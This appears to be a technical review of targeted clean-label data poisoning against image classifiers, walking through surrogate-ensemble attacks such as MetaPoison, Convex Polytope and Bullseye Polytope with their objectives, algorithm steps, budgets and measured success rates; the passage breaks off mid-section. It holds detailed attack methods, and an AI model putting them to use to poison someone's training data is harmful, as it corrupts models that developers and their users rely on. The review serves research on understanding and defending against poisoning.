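# Poisoning training data for a model whose weights are unknown, using an ensemble of surrogate models

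## What the attacker controls and what the attacker cannot see

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters or adds training examples so that a machine-learning model someone else trains on them behaves as the attacker wants. Developers often gather training data from the open web or from their users, so strangers can contribute to a dataset. These contributors rarely see the model. The developer keeps its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Researchers have therefore studied attackers who design their altered examples on substitute models, called surrogates, and rely on the effect carrying over to the real model, called the victim. Researchers call this effect transfer, and they call a group of surrogates used together an ensemble.

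Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including dog and bird. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and a separate test set. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) altered 500 of the dog photographs so that a network trained on the whole training set would classify one particular bird, an unaltered photograph from the test set, as a dog. The altered photographs still looked like dogs and kept the label "dog". Apart from a slight remapping of colours, no pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers then trained new networks from random initial weights. Most of them classified the chosen bird as a dog, while accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed.

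The altered dog images are called poisons, and they are clean-label because a person would still judge their labels correct. The bird is the target. The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker may alter, here 1%. The perturbation bound, ε, is the most the attacker may change any pixel value, here 8.

Targeted poisoning differs from three related attacks in what the attacker alters or wants. In an evasion attack, the model is already trained, and the attacker alters the test image to fool it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and later adds it to any test image they want the model to misclassify. An indiscriminate, or availability, attack lowers the model's accuracy in general, which the developer is likely to notice. Targeted poisoning leaves overall accuracy intact and needs no access to the input at test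 time, but the attacker has to choose the target in advance. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) object that researchers in some cases design the poisons for one exact image and then test on that same image, which does not show that the attack would survive even minor variations of it. If the target is a photograph of a bird, for example, the model might well correctly classify a second photograph of the same bird in different light.

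### The two-level problem

Suppose the training set holds $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and the attacker may alter the first $P$ of them. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change to image $i$, $F(x,\theta)$ the output of a network with weights $\theta$ for input $x$, $x_t$ the target, and $y_{\text{adv}}$ the label the attacker wants for it. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that is low when the output agrees with a given label. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write the attacker's problem in a form that reduces, for a single target, to

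$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta(\Delta)\ \text{minimises}\ \frac{\ell_1(\theta)+\dots+\ell_N(\theta)}{N}.$$

Here $\ell_i(\theta)=\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$ is the loss on training image $i$. No entry of $\Delta_i$ may exceed ε, and $\Delta_i=0$ for every image the attacker cannot alter.

The quantity on the left is the adversarial loss, which is low when the network assigns the attacker's chosen label to the target. The expression on the right is ordinary training, which the victim runs in good faith. The attacker controls only $\Delta$, which affects the adversarial loss only through the trained weights. The target never changes and never enters the training set. So the attacker has to predict how an entire training run will respond to slight changes in a small part of its data.

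The usual way to solve such a problem is to follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the poisons lowers the adversarial loss fastest. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{\Delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\left(\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\Delta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The last factor takes little computation. Most of the computation goes into $\partial\theta/\partial\Delta$, which describes how the finished weights would shift if a poison changed slightly. For simple models with a single best solution, an exact formula exists, but it requires solving equations in the second derivatives of the training loss. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, point out that its running time grows with the cube of the number of weights and its memory with the square.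 Their network for reading handwritten digits was small even then, with more than 450,000 weights, but its table of second derivatives would have had some 200 billion entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, and the training of deep networks usually stops short of one. Every attack on deep networks therefore approximates the true gradient.

There is a further difficulty, which the notation hides. It suggests that training on given data leads to one set of weights, whereas a deep network can end in many places. Which one it reaches depends on the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. An attacker who does not know the seed $s$ wants poisons that work on average over seeds:

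$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta_s(\Delta)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\Big].$$

Huang and colleagues describe poisoning a network trained from scratch as a problem of estimating an average. An ensemble estimates the average from several draws, while a single surrogate estimates it from one. Much of the dispute over surrogates is about how bad an estimate from one draw is.

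### Degrees of knowledge

How much the attacker can see depends heavily on whether the victim fine-tunes an existing network or trains one from scratch. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts an already trained network to new data, sometimes changing only the last layer, so an attacker who has the same starting network can see nearly everything that matters. The attacker loses that advantage when the victim trains from scratch. When Huang and colleagues started the surrogate and the victim from identical pretrained weights, about 25 poisons among 50,000 images succeeded every time. When the victim trained from scratch, the same method succeeded less often, even with twenty times as many poisons. Feature collision, an older technique that makes the poisons resemble the target in a network's internal representation, had worked for fine-tuning but never succeeded in their from-scratch tests,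 whatever the number of poisons.

The term "end-to-end training" can mislead here. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) use it in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* to report results for training in which all layers change together. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tabulates the set-ups of earlier papers. It classes this one as fine-tuning of a whole network and records no from-scratch test for the attack.

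When the victim trains from scratch, the attacker may be ignorant of any of these:

- the initial weights;
- the data order, meaning how the training program shuffles the images into batches;
- the augmentation, random crops and mirror flips that the program applies to images as it reads them;
- the architecture, that is, the number, kind and arrangement of the network's layers;
- the training settings, such as the step size, the batch size and the number of epochs (passes over the whole dataset);
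- the rest of the training data.

The initial weights, data order and random crops change from run to run, so even an attacker with the victim's code could not know them in advance unless the code fixed the random seed.

A white-box attacker knows everything on the list. A grey-box attacker, as Geiping and colleagues use the term, knows the architecture but not the initial weights, the data order or the augmentation. A black-box attacker does not know the architecture either. Usage varies considerably, though. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the black-box attacker as one who queries the victim and observes its outputs.

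| Source | Term | Architecture | Training data | Queries to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | grey-box | known | the poisoned part is enough | none |
| Zhu and colleagues | black-box | unknown | known, or similar data available | none |
| Huang and colleagues, on a commercial service | black-box | unknown | known | none while designing poisons |
| Cinà and colleagues | black-box transfer | partly known or imitated | partly known or imitated | none |
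| Cinà and colleagues | black-box query | unknown | unknown | yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | black-box | unknown | unknown | yes |

Two "black-box" success rates can thus come from attackers with very different advantages. An attacker who knows that the victim will train on CIFAR-10 can train surrogates on almost the same images, which provides much of what the attack needs to succeed.

### How experimenters count success

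The attack success rate is the share of trained victims that give the target the label the attacker chose. If the attacker wants a bird labelled "dog" and the network labels it "frog", the attack has failed, even though the network misclassified the bird. In their main from-scratch experiments, Huang and colleagues made a separate set of poisons for each of ten target images. They trained six victims on each set with different seeds, for a total of 60 victims per pair of classes. They compared these victims with networks trained on clean data, most of which labelled the birds correctly.

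The sixty victims count as somewhere between ten and sixty independent trials. The same experiments showed that some targets are much easier to attack than others, and six networks trained on poisons for one easy target will tend to succeed together. In another test, Huang and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success and reported rates of 100% for a bird and 95% for an airplane, at a budget of 10%. Those rates are not comparable with rates for hitting one chosen label.

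### Why evasion attacks transfer more easily

Researchers knew that evasion attacks transfer between models well before anyone tried to transfer clean-label poisons. In an evasion attack, the weights $\theta$ stay fixed during the attack, and the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes $\mathcal{L}(F(x_t+\delta,\theta),y_{\text{adv}})$ low. If the weights are secret but the attacker can query the model, the attacker can collect its outputs on many inputs, train a surrogate to reproduce them, and use the surrogate to find $\delta$.

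Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why poisoning is harder than evasion. First, the victim model does not exist when the attacker makes the poisons, so its decision boundary, the line it draws between classes, is still unsettled and will depend partly on the poisons themselves. Second, the attacker cannot query the model before it is trained, and may not be able to afterwards either, as with a vehicle's vision system. A surrogate for poisoning has to represent all the models that the victim's training might produce, whereas one for evasion can imitate a particular model.

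### Surrogates before deep networks

Poisoning attacks first used substitutes for training data that the attacker could not see. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked a filter that learned from its users' mail, which the attacker could not read. They filled junk messages with words likely to occur in legitimate mail, so that the filter would learn to treat those words as signs of spam. A list of 90,000 words from internet newsgroups did more damage than a longer English dictionary, because it was closer to how people write. With either list, a training set containing 1% poisons was enough to make the filter useless to most users. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, introduced the two-level problem for a simple kind of classifier that separates two classes with a boundary.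 One mislabelled and optimised image raised the classifier's error on handwritten digits from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed that the attacker had the victim's training data, called this generally unrealistic, and suggested that a sample from the same source could replace it. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) still listed this substitution as something to investigate.

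Muñoz-González and colleagues ran the first systematic test of surrogate models in 2017, again with poisons whose labels the attacker controlled. On spam and ransomware data, poisons made on one linear model harmed another linear model about as much as the one they were made on, and harmed a small neural network somewhat less. Poisons made on the neural network transferred poorly. The attack almost completely failed against a deeper network trained on handwritten digits. Ten poisons among 1,000 training images made no significant difference to the network they were made for, and poisons made on a linear model had no effect on it. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues found that transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the attacked model is and how complex the surrogate is. At that point it was reasonable to think that deep networks trained from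 scratch might resist poisoning.

### Three views

The 2020 experiments ended that hope, at least for CIFAR-10, and started a disagreement about why such attacks work. Huang and colleagues argue that poisons made on one surrogate fit that network at one point in its training and fail on a newly initialised one, so the attacker needs many surrogates at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues, a group with mostly the same members, maintain that a single trained surrogate is enough if the poisons push the victim's weights in the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would. They find that an ensemble helps modestly but takes much more computation. Schwarzschild and colleagues contend that published success rates depend so heavily on the network, training method and dataset size that comparisons between attacks are misleading.

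## The first ensembles: surrounding the target in several networks' features

Before the dispute of 2020, researchers had designed clean-label poisons on ensembles of deep networks, for victims that fine-tune an existing network. Their approach uses features, the numbers a network computes in its second-to-last layer. The last layer is a linear classifier, which divides the feature space into classes with flat boundaries. If the target's features lie among those of the poisons, a classifier that learns the poisons' label will tend to give the target that label too. An attacker who cannot see the victim's features can place the target among the poisons in the features of many surrogates and hope that it also lies among them in the victim's.

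### Feature collision

The simplest arrangement places a poison on top of the target. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, called this a feature collision. The attacker takes a base image $b$ from the class that the target should end up in. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, the poison is

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2 .$$

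The first term is small when the network represents the poison and the target $x_t$ similarly. The second term keeps the poison looking like the base image $b$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The algorithm alternates a gradient step on the first term with a step that pulls the image back towards $b$.

A clean network would put the finished poison in the target's class. When the developer retrains the last layer with the poison labelled correctly, the boundary has to shift to put the poison in its labelled class, and the target, which is close to it in feature space, usually ends up in that class too. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a large image classifier whose weights the attacker knew. They retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. A single poison among 1,801 training images succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target.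 The boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average.

The task favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success is not generally possible. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) measured success rates of only 15–35% for feature collision on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, depending on the perturbation bound. The attacker in those tests again knew the pretrained network and made 500 poisons.

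For an attacker who does not know $\phi$, Zhu and colleagues wrote an ensemble version. With $m$ surrogates whose features are $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$, and $k$ poisons $p_1,\dots,p_k$, the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{FC}}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\lVert\phi_i(p_j)-\phi_i(x_t)\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_i(x_t)\rVert^2}.$$

Networks differ in how many features they compute and how large the values are. Dividing each network's term by the squared length of the target's features keeps any one network from dominating the sum.

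They tested this version mainly to show its weakness. A feature vector has hundreds to thousands of entries, and the loss pulls every entry of every poison towards the target's, in every surrogate at once. The optimisation often drew the target into the poison images. In one example, where the target was a fish and the base images showed hooks, one poison acquired the fish's tail and another almost a whole fish, which a person checking the labels would notice. The victim's features also differ from the surrogates', so poisons that closely match the target in the surrogates may still land some way from it in the victim.

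### Convex Polytope

Zhu and colleagues' own attack, Convex Polytope, drops the requirement that any poison should match the target. It uses the fact that the two following statements are equivalent:

1. Every linear classifier that gives all the poisons a certain label also gives the target that label.
2. The target's features are a convex combination of the poisons' features, that is, a weighted average whose weights are never negative and add up to 1.

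The set of all such averages is the polytope that has the outermost poisons as its corners.

Suppose a network has only two features, with the poisons at $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$ and the target at $(1,1)$. A linear classifier computes a score $w_1a+w_2b+c$ for the point $(a,b)$ and labels the point "ship" if the score is positive. The poisons' scores are $c$ and $2w_1+2w_2+c$, and the target's score is $w_1+w_2+c$, halfway between them. If both poisons are labeled "ship", their scores are positive, so the target's score is positive too, whatever the weights are.

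If the poisons move much closer to the target, to $(1.5,1)$ and $(1.5,1.5)$, the feature-collision loss falls from 2 to 0.375, yet the attack can now fail. A vertical boundary at $a=1.25$ leaves both poisons on the ship side and the target on the other. The same construction proves the other half of the equivalence. If the target lies outside the polytope, a boundary between the target and the polytope's nearest point, at right angles to the line joining them, puts all the poisons on one side and the target on the other.

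In a second network, the same three images will have different features. Suppose that the poisons now lie at $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$ and the target still at $(1,1)$. The target is again between them, but the weights that produce it are ¾ and ¼ instead of ½ and ½. Convex Polytope therefore gives each surrogate its own weights $c_{ij}$:

$$\min_{p,\,c}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert\phi_i(x_t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,\phi_i(p_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_i(x_t)\rVert^2},\qquad c_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}=1,$$

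with every poison within ε of its base image. The loss is zero when the target lies inside the poisons' polytope in every surrogate, wherever in the polytope that happens to be.

The guarantee rarely applies exactly. Five poisons span at most four dimensions of a space that has hundreds, so the target will almost always lie slightly outside their polytope, and the attack depends on it being close enough. Suppose the victim misclassifies the target when the distance is below some value ρ. Under feature collision, the target must be within ρ of one of the poisons. Convex Polytope only requires it to be within ρ of some point in the polytope, a larger region that leaves more room for differences between the surrogates and the victim.

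The algorithm solves for the weights and the poisons in turn:

1. Hold the poisons fixed and find the best weights for each surrogate.
2. Hold the weights fixed and take one gradient step on the poisons, through all the surrogates.
3. Clip every pixel that has moved further than ε from the base image.

Zhu and colleagues ran up to 4,000 rounds of this. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) timed the method with 18 surrogates. Making five poisons for one target took about 17 hours on a graphics processor, and the search for weights took about 15 of those hours. Zhu and colleagues had expected that search to be quick, since it involves only about five numbers per surrogate.

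Memory limits how many surrogates an attacker can use at once. Zhu and colleagues added variety with dropout, which switches off each unit of a network at random with probability $q$ and multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by $1/(1-q)$ to keep the average output the same. Dropout normally runs only during training, but they left it on while designing poisons, so each gradient step used a different random subset of each surrogate's units. In the one example for which they plot the losses, dropout brought the poisons' polytope considerably closer to the target in the victims' features. But the versions of a network that dropout produces still share its weights, and Aghakhani and colleagues say dropout provides only some of the diversity that a larger ensemble would.

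### Results on victims the attacker had not seen

Zhu and colleagues trained their surrogates and victims on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned each victim on 500 others until it overfitted them. Five of the 500 were poisoned ships, a budget of 1%. They repeated the attack for 50 different target frogs. Their perturbation bound was 25.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, about three times the bound in *MetaPoison*. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe a poison made at this bound as extremely noisy.

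For victims that retrained only the last layer, the ensemble had 18 surrogates, made by training six architectures with three dropout rates each. Six of the eight victims shared an architecture with some surrogates but had different seeds. The other two, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, had architectures that the ensemble lacked. Feature collision's success rate did not exceed 50% on any victim, while Convex Polytope's was near or above 50% on most.

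These surrogates had been trained on the same images as the victims. Convex Polytope still worked to some extent when the two training sets did not overlap, and Aghakhani and colleagues later put its success rate in that case at 20–25%.

Fine-tuning the whole network was much harder to attack. The ensemble had 12 surrogates from four architectures, and four of the eight victims had architectures outside it. Poisons designed on the last layer's features almost always failed. Their success rate was 0% on ResNet50, which was in the ensemble, and highest on ResNet18, which was not. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger network learns to tell the frog from the poisoned ships when all its layers can change.

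They responded by applying the objective at several depths of each surrogate and adding up the losses. The shallower layers form a weaker network, which is less able to separate the target from the poisons. The success rate then rose above 60% on all four architectures in the ensemble, but GoogLeNet, whose design differs most from those four, remained very difficult to attack. Zhu and colleagues compared objectives and did not vary the size of the ensemble, so their experiments don't show how many of the 12 or 18 surrogates the attack needed.

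### Bullseye Polytope

A weakness of Convex Polytope is that its loss can reach zero while the target is still close to the polytope's edge. In the two-feature example, with poisons at $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$, a target at $(0.1,0.1)$ also gives a loss of zero, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. The optimisation can stop there, but in a victim with slightly different features the target could easily fall beyond the end of the line. Aghakhani and colleagues argue that targets regularly end up near the edge, because the loss stops falling once the target has crossed into the polytope.

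Their attack, Bullseye Polytope, fixes every weight at $1/k$, which removes the slow search for weights. The loss is then lowest when the target coincides with the average of the poisons, at the centre of the polytope. This condition is stricter than Convex Polytope's. The second network above, with poisons at $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$, would not satisfy it because their average is $(2,2)$. The condition is still much looser than feature collision, which puts every poison on the target rather than only their average. For poisons at $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$, the loss with equal weights is 0 and the feature-collision loss is 2. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore correct Zhu and colleagues, who had described ensemble feature collision as Convex Polytope with all weights equal.

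When victims fine-tuned the whole network, the paper's attack had a success rate 26.75 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's and ran twelve times as fast, taking 98 minutes per target instead of 1,180. These figures are averages over the same eight victim architectures, with 12 surrogates and 1,500 rounds of optimisation. Centring the target accounts for 18.25 of the points. The rest came from averaging each poison's features over three random draws of dropout at every step, which steadied the optimisation. The gap in success may be partly due to the limit of 1,500 rounds, since Convex Polytope converges more slowly and Zhu and colleagues had allowed up to 4,000. Neither attack transferred to GoogLeNet.

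When the victims retrained only the last layer, the three-draw version gained 7.44 points, averaged over the whole optimisation, and ran 11 times faster. Centring barely helped when the surrogates and victims shared no training images.

Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights to test whether the central position mattered or fixing the weights was enough. Poisons generally transferred better when the weights were more even, especially to unseen architectures. Convex Polytope's optimization produced weights about as uneven as if only three of the five poisons had counted.

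They also tested conditions missing from the earlier experiments, again on victims that retrained only the last layer. Success averaged 41% across all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 47% for frogs and ships. In a shorter run with one dropout draw, lowering the perturbation bound from 25.5 to about 8 reduced success from 42.5% to 33%, while doubling the number of poisons to ten raised it to 57.75%. Most failures occurred because the fine-tuning data contained clean images of the target's own class that lay close to the target and outweighed the poisons.

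Another experiment addressed the objection that such attacks work only for one exact photograph. The researchers replaced the target's features with the average features of several photographs of the same car, taken from different angles. With the same five poisons, the success rate on angles they had not used rose by more than 16 percentage points, to just under 50%.

Results for Bullseye Polytope also show that feature-based poisons transfer poorly from a single surrogate. In the common benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the attacker has one pretrained ResNet-18 and a perturbation bound of 8. When the victim used the same network and retrained its last layer, Bullseye succeeded in 85% of trials. When Aghakhani and colleagues tried the same poisons on a ResNet-18 with different weights, success fell to 10%. Their ensemble experiments also used different data and a different perturbation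 bound, so comparing the two sets of results does not show exactly how much an ensemble adds.

### Why the features must hardly change

All these attacks assume that the victim's features stay roughly the same when it trains on the poisons. Shafahi and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail when every layer is retrained. They took a small network already trained on CIFAR-10, made a poisoned frog whose features coincided with those of an airplane, and retrained the whole network. The boundary in the last layer barely moved, but the early layers changed so that the poison's features returned to those of the other frogs, while the airplane's stayed among those of the other airplanes. The poison had exploited a flaw in the early layers that made this frog resemble an airplane, and because the poison was correctly labeled, training on it corrected the flaw.

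They partly overcame this by using 50 poisons made from different base images and blending the target into each at 30% opacity. About 60% of attacks on birds then succeeded. Even so, the victim model started from pretrained weights and trained for only ten epochs with a very small step size.

A victim trained from scratch learns its features from data that already includes the correctly labelled poisons. The surrogates in these ensembles had all finished training on clean images. Poisons designed on them exploit flaws that the victim may never develop, or may correct long before training ends. This would explain why feature collision never worked in Huang and colleagues' from-scratch tests. Success rates for CIFAR-10 in the common benchmark are almost as low, at 1.33% for feature collision, 0.67% for Convex Polytope and 2.33% for Bullseye Polytope.

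The exception is Bullseye Polytope on TinyImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that it succeeded in 44% of 25 trials against networks trained from scratch. In 2026, Han and colleagues measured 30% over 20 trials with the same architecture. The benchmark's 250 poisons make up half of the 500 images in a TinyImageNet class, while its 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 make up only a tenth of a class, which may partly explain why the attack did better on TinyImageNet. It can't be the whole explanation, because with the same number of poisons on TinyImageNet, feature collision succeeded in only 4% of trials and Convex Polytope in none.

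## The case for many surrogates at different stages of training

*MetaPoison*, the attack of Huang and colleagues, briefly trains surrogates on data containing the poisons, measures the resulting adversarial loss, and changes the poisons to lower it. It does not depend on where the poisons and the target lie in a network's feature space.

The simplest version would use one surrogate and alternate between training it and improving the poisons. As Huang and colleagues found, such poisons come to fit only the last epochs of the surrogate's training, whereas every victim starts out newly initialised. The researchers wanted poisons that would lower the adversarial loss at any point in training and from any random start. With the symbols of the two-level problem, their aim is roughly

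$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,j}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\tilde\theta_{s,j}(\Delta)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\Big].$$

Here $s$ is the seed, $j$ is the number of epochs the network has completed, and $\tilde\theta_{s,j}(\Delta)$ are its weights after a few more training steps on data that includes the poisons. In an earlier version of the paper, submitted to the ICLR conference, Huang and colleagues started from an average over $M$ independently trained networks, each at the end of its training. Solving that problem directly was infeasible, so they used partly trained networks and looked only a few training steps ahead.

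### Looking a few steps ahead

A victim in these experiments trains for 200 epochs of 400 batches each, or 80,000 steps. Differentiating through all of them would require a record of every operation. In 2020 Huang and colleagues called this intractable, because a record of about 100,000 steps would not fit on any existing machine and the gradients would probably shrink to nothing or blow up.

A single step is much easier. If the step size is $\alpha$ and the training loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$, the weights after one step are

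$$\tilde\theta=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta,\Delta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial\tilde\theta}{\partial\Delta}=-\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\Delta}.$$

This stands in for $\partial\theta/\partial\Delta$, the factor that makes the true gradient require so much computation. Standard software can multiply by this substitute without forming the full matrix of second derivatives. For $K$ steps, the program repeats the update $K$ times and differentiates through all of them. The result shows how a small change to a poison would shift the adversarial loss $K$ steps later.

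### The algorithm

The surrogates form a staggered ensemble, meaning that its members have trained for different numbers of epochs. Before designing any poisons, the attacker initialises $M$ networks at random and trains network $m$ for $\lfloor mT/M\rfloor$ epochs, where $T$ is the length of a surrogate's run and the brackets mean rounding down. The attacker also picks the images to alter. Each round then goes as follows:

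1. Copy the weights of every surrogate.
2. Train each copy for $K$ steps on data that includes the current poisons.
3. Compute the adversarial loss of each copy on the target, and average the $M$ losses.
4. Differentiate the average with respect to the poisons' pixels, take one step that lowers it, and move any pixel that has gone beyond the perturbation bound back to the bound.
5. Discard the copies and train each original surrogate for one epoch on clean data.
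6. If a surrogate has gone past epoch $T$, give it new random weights and start it again from epoch 0.

Step 5 trains the surrogates on clean data, whereas the victim trains on the poisons throughout. Huang and colleagues tried training the surrogates on the poisons as well, but clean data worked better in practice.

The actual program merges some of these steps because networks train on small batches. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, a batch of 125 contains 1.25 poisons on average, and more than a quarter of batches contain none. The program therefore trains each surrogate for a whole epoch, looks ahead whenever a batch contains a poison, and stores that poison's gradient. It changes the poisons only at the end of the epoch, when every poison has a gradient from every surrogate.

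### One round with four surrogates

Suppose $M=4$ and $T=24$. The four surrogates, A to D, start with 6, 12, 18 and 24 epochs of training.

In the first round, the program copies all four surrogates, trains the copies for $K$ steps on the poisoned data, and computes the adversarial loss of each. Suppose a change to the poisons would lower the loss by 2 on D, the most trained surrogate, but raise it by 1 on each of the others. An attacker who had only D would make this change. An attacker with all four would reject it because it would raise the average loss across the stages of training by 0.25.

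The program then updates the poisons and trains each original surrogate for one epoch on clean data. A, B and C have now trained for 7, 13 and 19 epochs. D has reached 25, one more than $T$, so it gets new random weights and returns to epoch 0. In the second round, the poisons therefore have to work on an untrained network as well as three partly trained ones.

| Start of round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
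| 1 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 0 |
| 8 | 13 | 19 | 0 | 6 |
| 14 | 19 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

The surrogates take turns to restart, so every update draws on early, middle and late stages of the run.

### Settings and cost

Huang and colleagues used 24 surrogates, one for each epoch from 1 to 24, with $K=2$ and 60 rounds. Most of their surrogates were small six-layer convolutional networks. Designing 500 poisons took about six hours on a graphics processor, as Geiping and colleagues later recounted.

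Much of the computation is ordinary training. Staggering the surrogates takes $1+2+\dots+24=300$ epochs, and the 60 rounds add $60\times24=1{,}440$ more. The total of 1,740 epochs is nearly nine times the 200 needed to train one victim, not counting the look-ahead steps. But because the surrogates learn only from clean data, an attacker could train them once and reuse them for other targets.

Each of the 24 surrogates restarts with new random weights every 25 rounds, so about 80 different sets of initial weights contribute to the poisons over the 60 rounds. The surrogates cover only the early stages of training. They never get past epoch 24, while the victim continues to epoch 200.

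### Why averaging would help, and then stop helping

A short calculation, which is not a result of the paper, illustrates how a larger ensemble could produce better poisons and why the benefit would level off.

Suppose that each surrogate's gradient is the gradient the attacker really needs plus an error. The error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two surrogates have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average over $M$ surrogates adds up $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances:

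$$\frac{1}{M^2}\Big[M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big]=\sigma^2\Big[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big].$$

With $\rho=0.2$, the variance falls as follows:

| Surrogates ($M$) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 24 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, as a share of $\sigma^2$ | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Going from one surrogate to eight removes 70% of the variance. Another 16 surrogates remove only 7 percentage points more, and no number of surrogates could bring the variance below 20% of its level with one surrogate.

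Averaging over the surrogates removes errors peculiar to one network, such as those caused by its initial weights or the order of its training data. The errors that remain are those the surrogates share, because they all have the same architecture, look only two steps ahead, and stop at epoch 24.

The formula covers one update. Over many updates, a single surrogate that reused its random seed could do worse than the formula predicts, because its peculiarities would push the poisons the same way each round. Using a new seed each round would make the errors differ, so some would cancel.

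If the best change to a poison depends on the stage of training, then 24 surrogates that have all just finished training share an error, because none of them resembles a victim early in training. Adding more finished surrogates would not correct this error. Staggering the surrogates across stages of training would lower the correlation $\rho$ between their errors, whereas adding surrogates lowers only $(1-\rho)/M$. Whether staggering matters in practice depends on how much the useful gradient changes during training, which experiments would have to measure.

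### Results on new seeds

In the main from-scratch experiments, the victims and surrogates had the same architecture, training settings and, apart from the poisons, training images. They differed only in their seeds. Over 60 victims for each pair of classes, Huang and colleagues measured success rates of 40–90% at a budget of 1%, depending on the architecture and classes. For dog poisons and bird targets, the rate was 72% on ResNet20, a 20-layer network. Their earlier version reported rates above 50% only for budgets of 3–10%, with twice the perturbation bound.

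Success fell most when the budget shrank from 1% to 0.1%. Some attacks worked with a budget of 0.01%, or five images, and a single altered dog image was occasionally enough against ResNet20. Networks trained on clean data also mislabeled some target birds, so a few successes at the smallest budgets are weak evidence that the poison worked.

The poisons also worked, to varying degrees, on victims with other training settings and architectures and on a commercial service.

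For the 1% figures, the researchers designed 5,000 poisons, using every dog in the training set, but inserted only 500 of them. In a test on one target bird, this worked better than designing exactly 500 poisons from the same images. They had not expected this, and suggest that having more pixels to adjust makes the optimisation easier. The 1% figures therefore apply to an attacker who can do calculations on a whole class but alters only a tenth of it.

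For the same bird, Huang and colleagues designed six sets of 500 poisons with different random seeds and trained 300 victims on each set. The adversarial loss they measured is negative when the network gives the target the attacker's label and positive otherwise. The victims' losses were spread around zero in almost exactly the same way for all six sets, so each set poisoned about half its victims. With 24 surrogates, then, it hardly mattered which random networks the attacker had drawn. Results still varied with the victim's own seed, and a larger ensemble might do little to reduce that variation.

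Other measurements show that the poisons act gradually. The researchers trained 72 ResNet20 victims on clean data, 72 with a poison budget of 0.5% and 72 with a budget of 5%, and tracked the adversarial loss for one bird image. The loss started at about the same level in all three groups, then rose to about 12 in the clean victims, stayed around zero in those with a 0.5% budget, and fell to about −6 in those with a 5% budget. Accuracy on the training and test images followed the same curve in all three groups, so a developer watching accuracy would not have noticed the poisoning.

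In a separate attack with 50 poisons, the target's features moved steadily from its own class towards the poisons' class over 200 epochs, while the network learned to separate the other images of the two classes. This supports the idea that poisons should work at many points in training, and shows that they keep working long after epoch 24, at stages no surrogate had reached.

### The loss on the surrogates is a poor guide

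An attacker naturally monitors the adversarial loss averaged over the surrogates, since the algorithm minimises it. Huang and colleagues tested how well this loss predicts success by saving the poisons at intervals over 200 rounds and training 20 new victim models on each saved set. The poisons were images of frogs, the target was an image of an airplane, and the poison budget was 10%.

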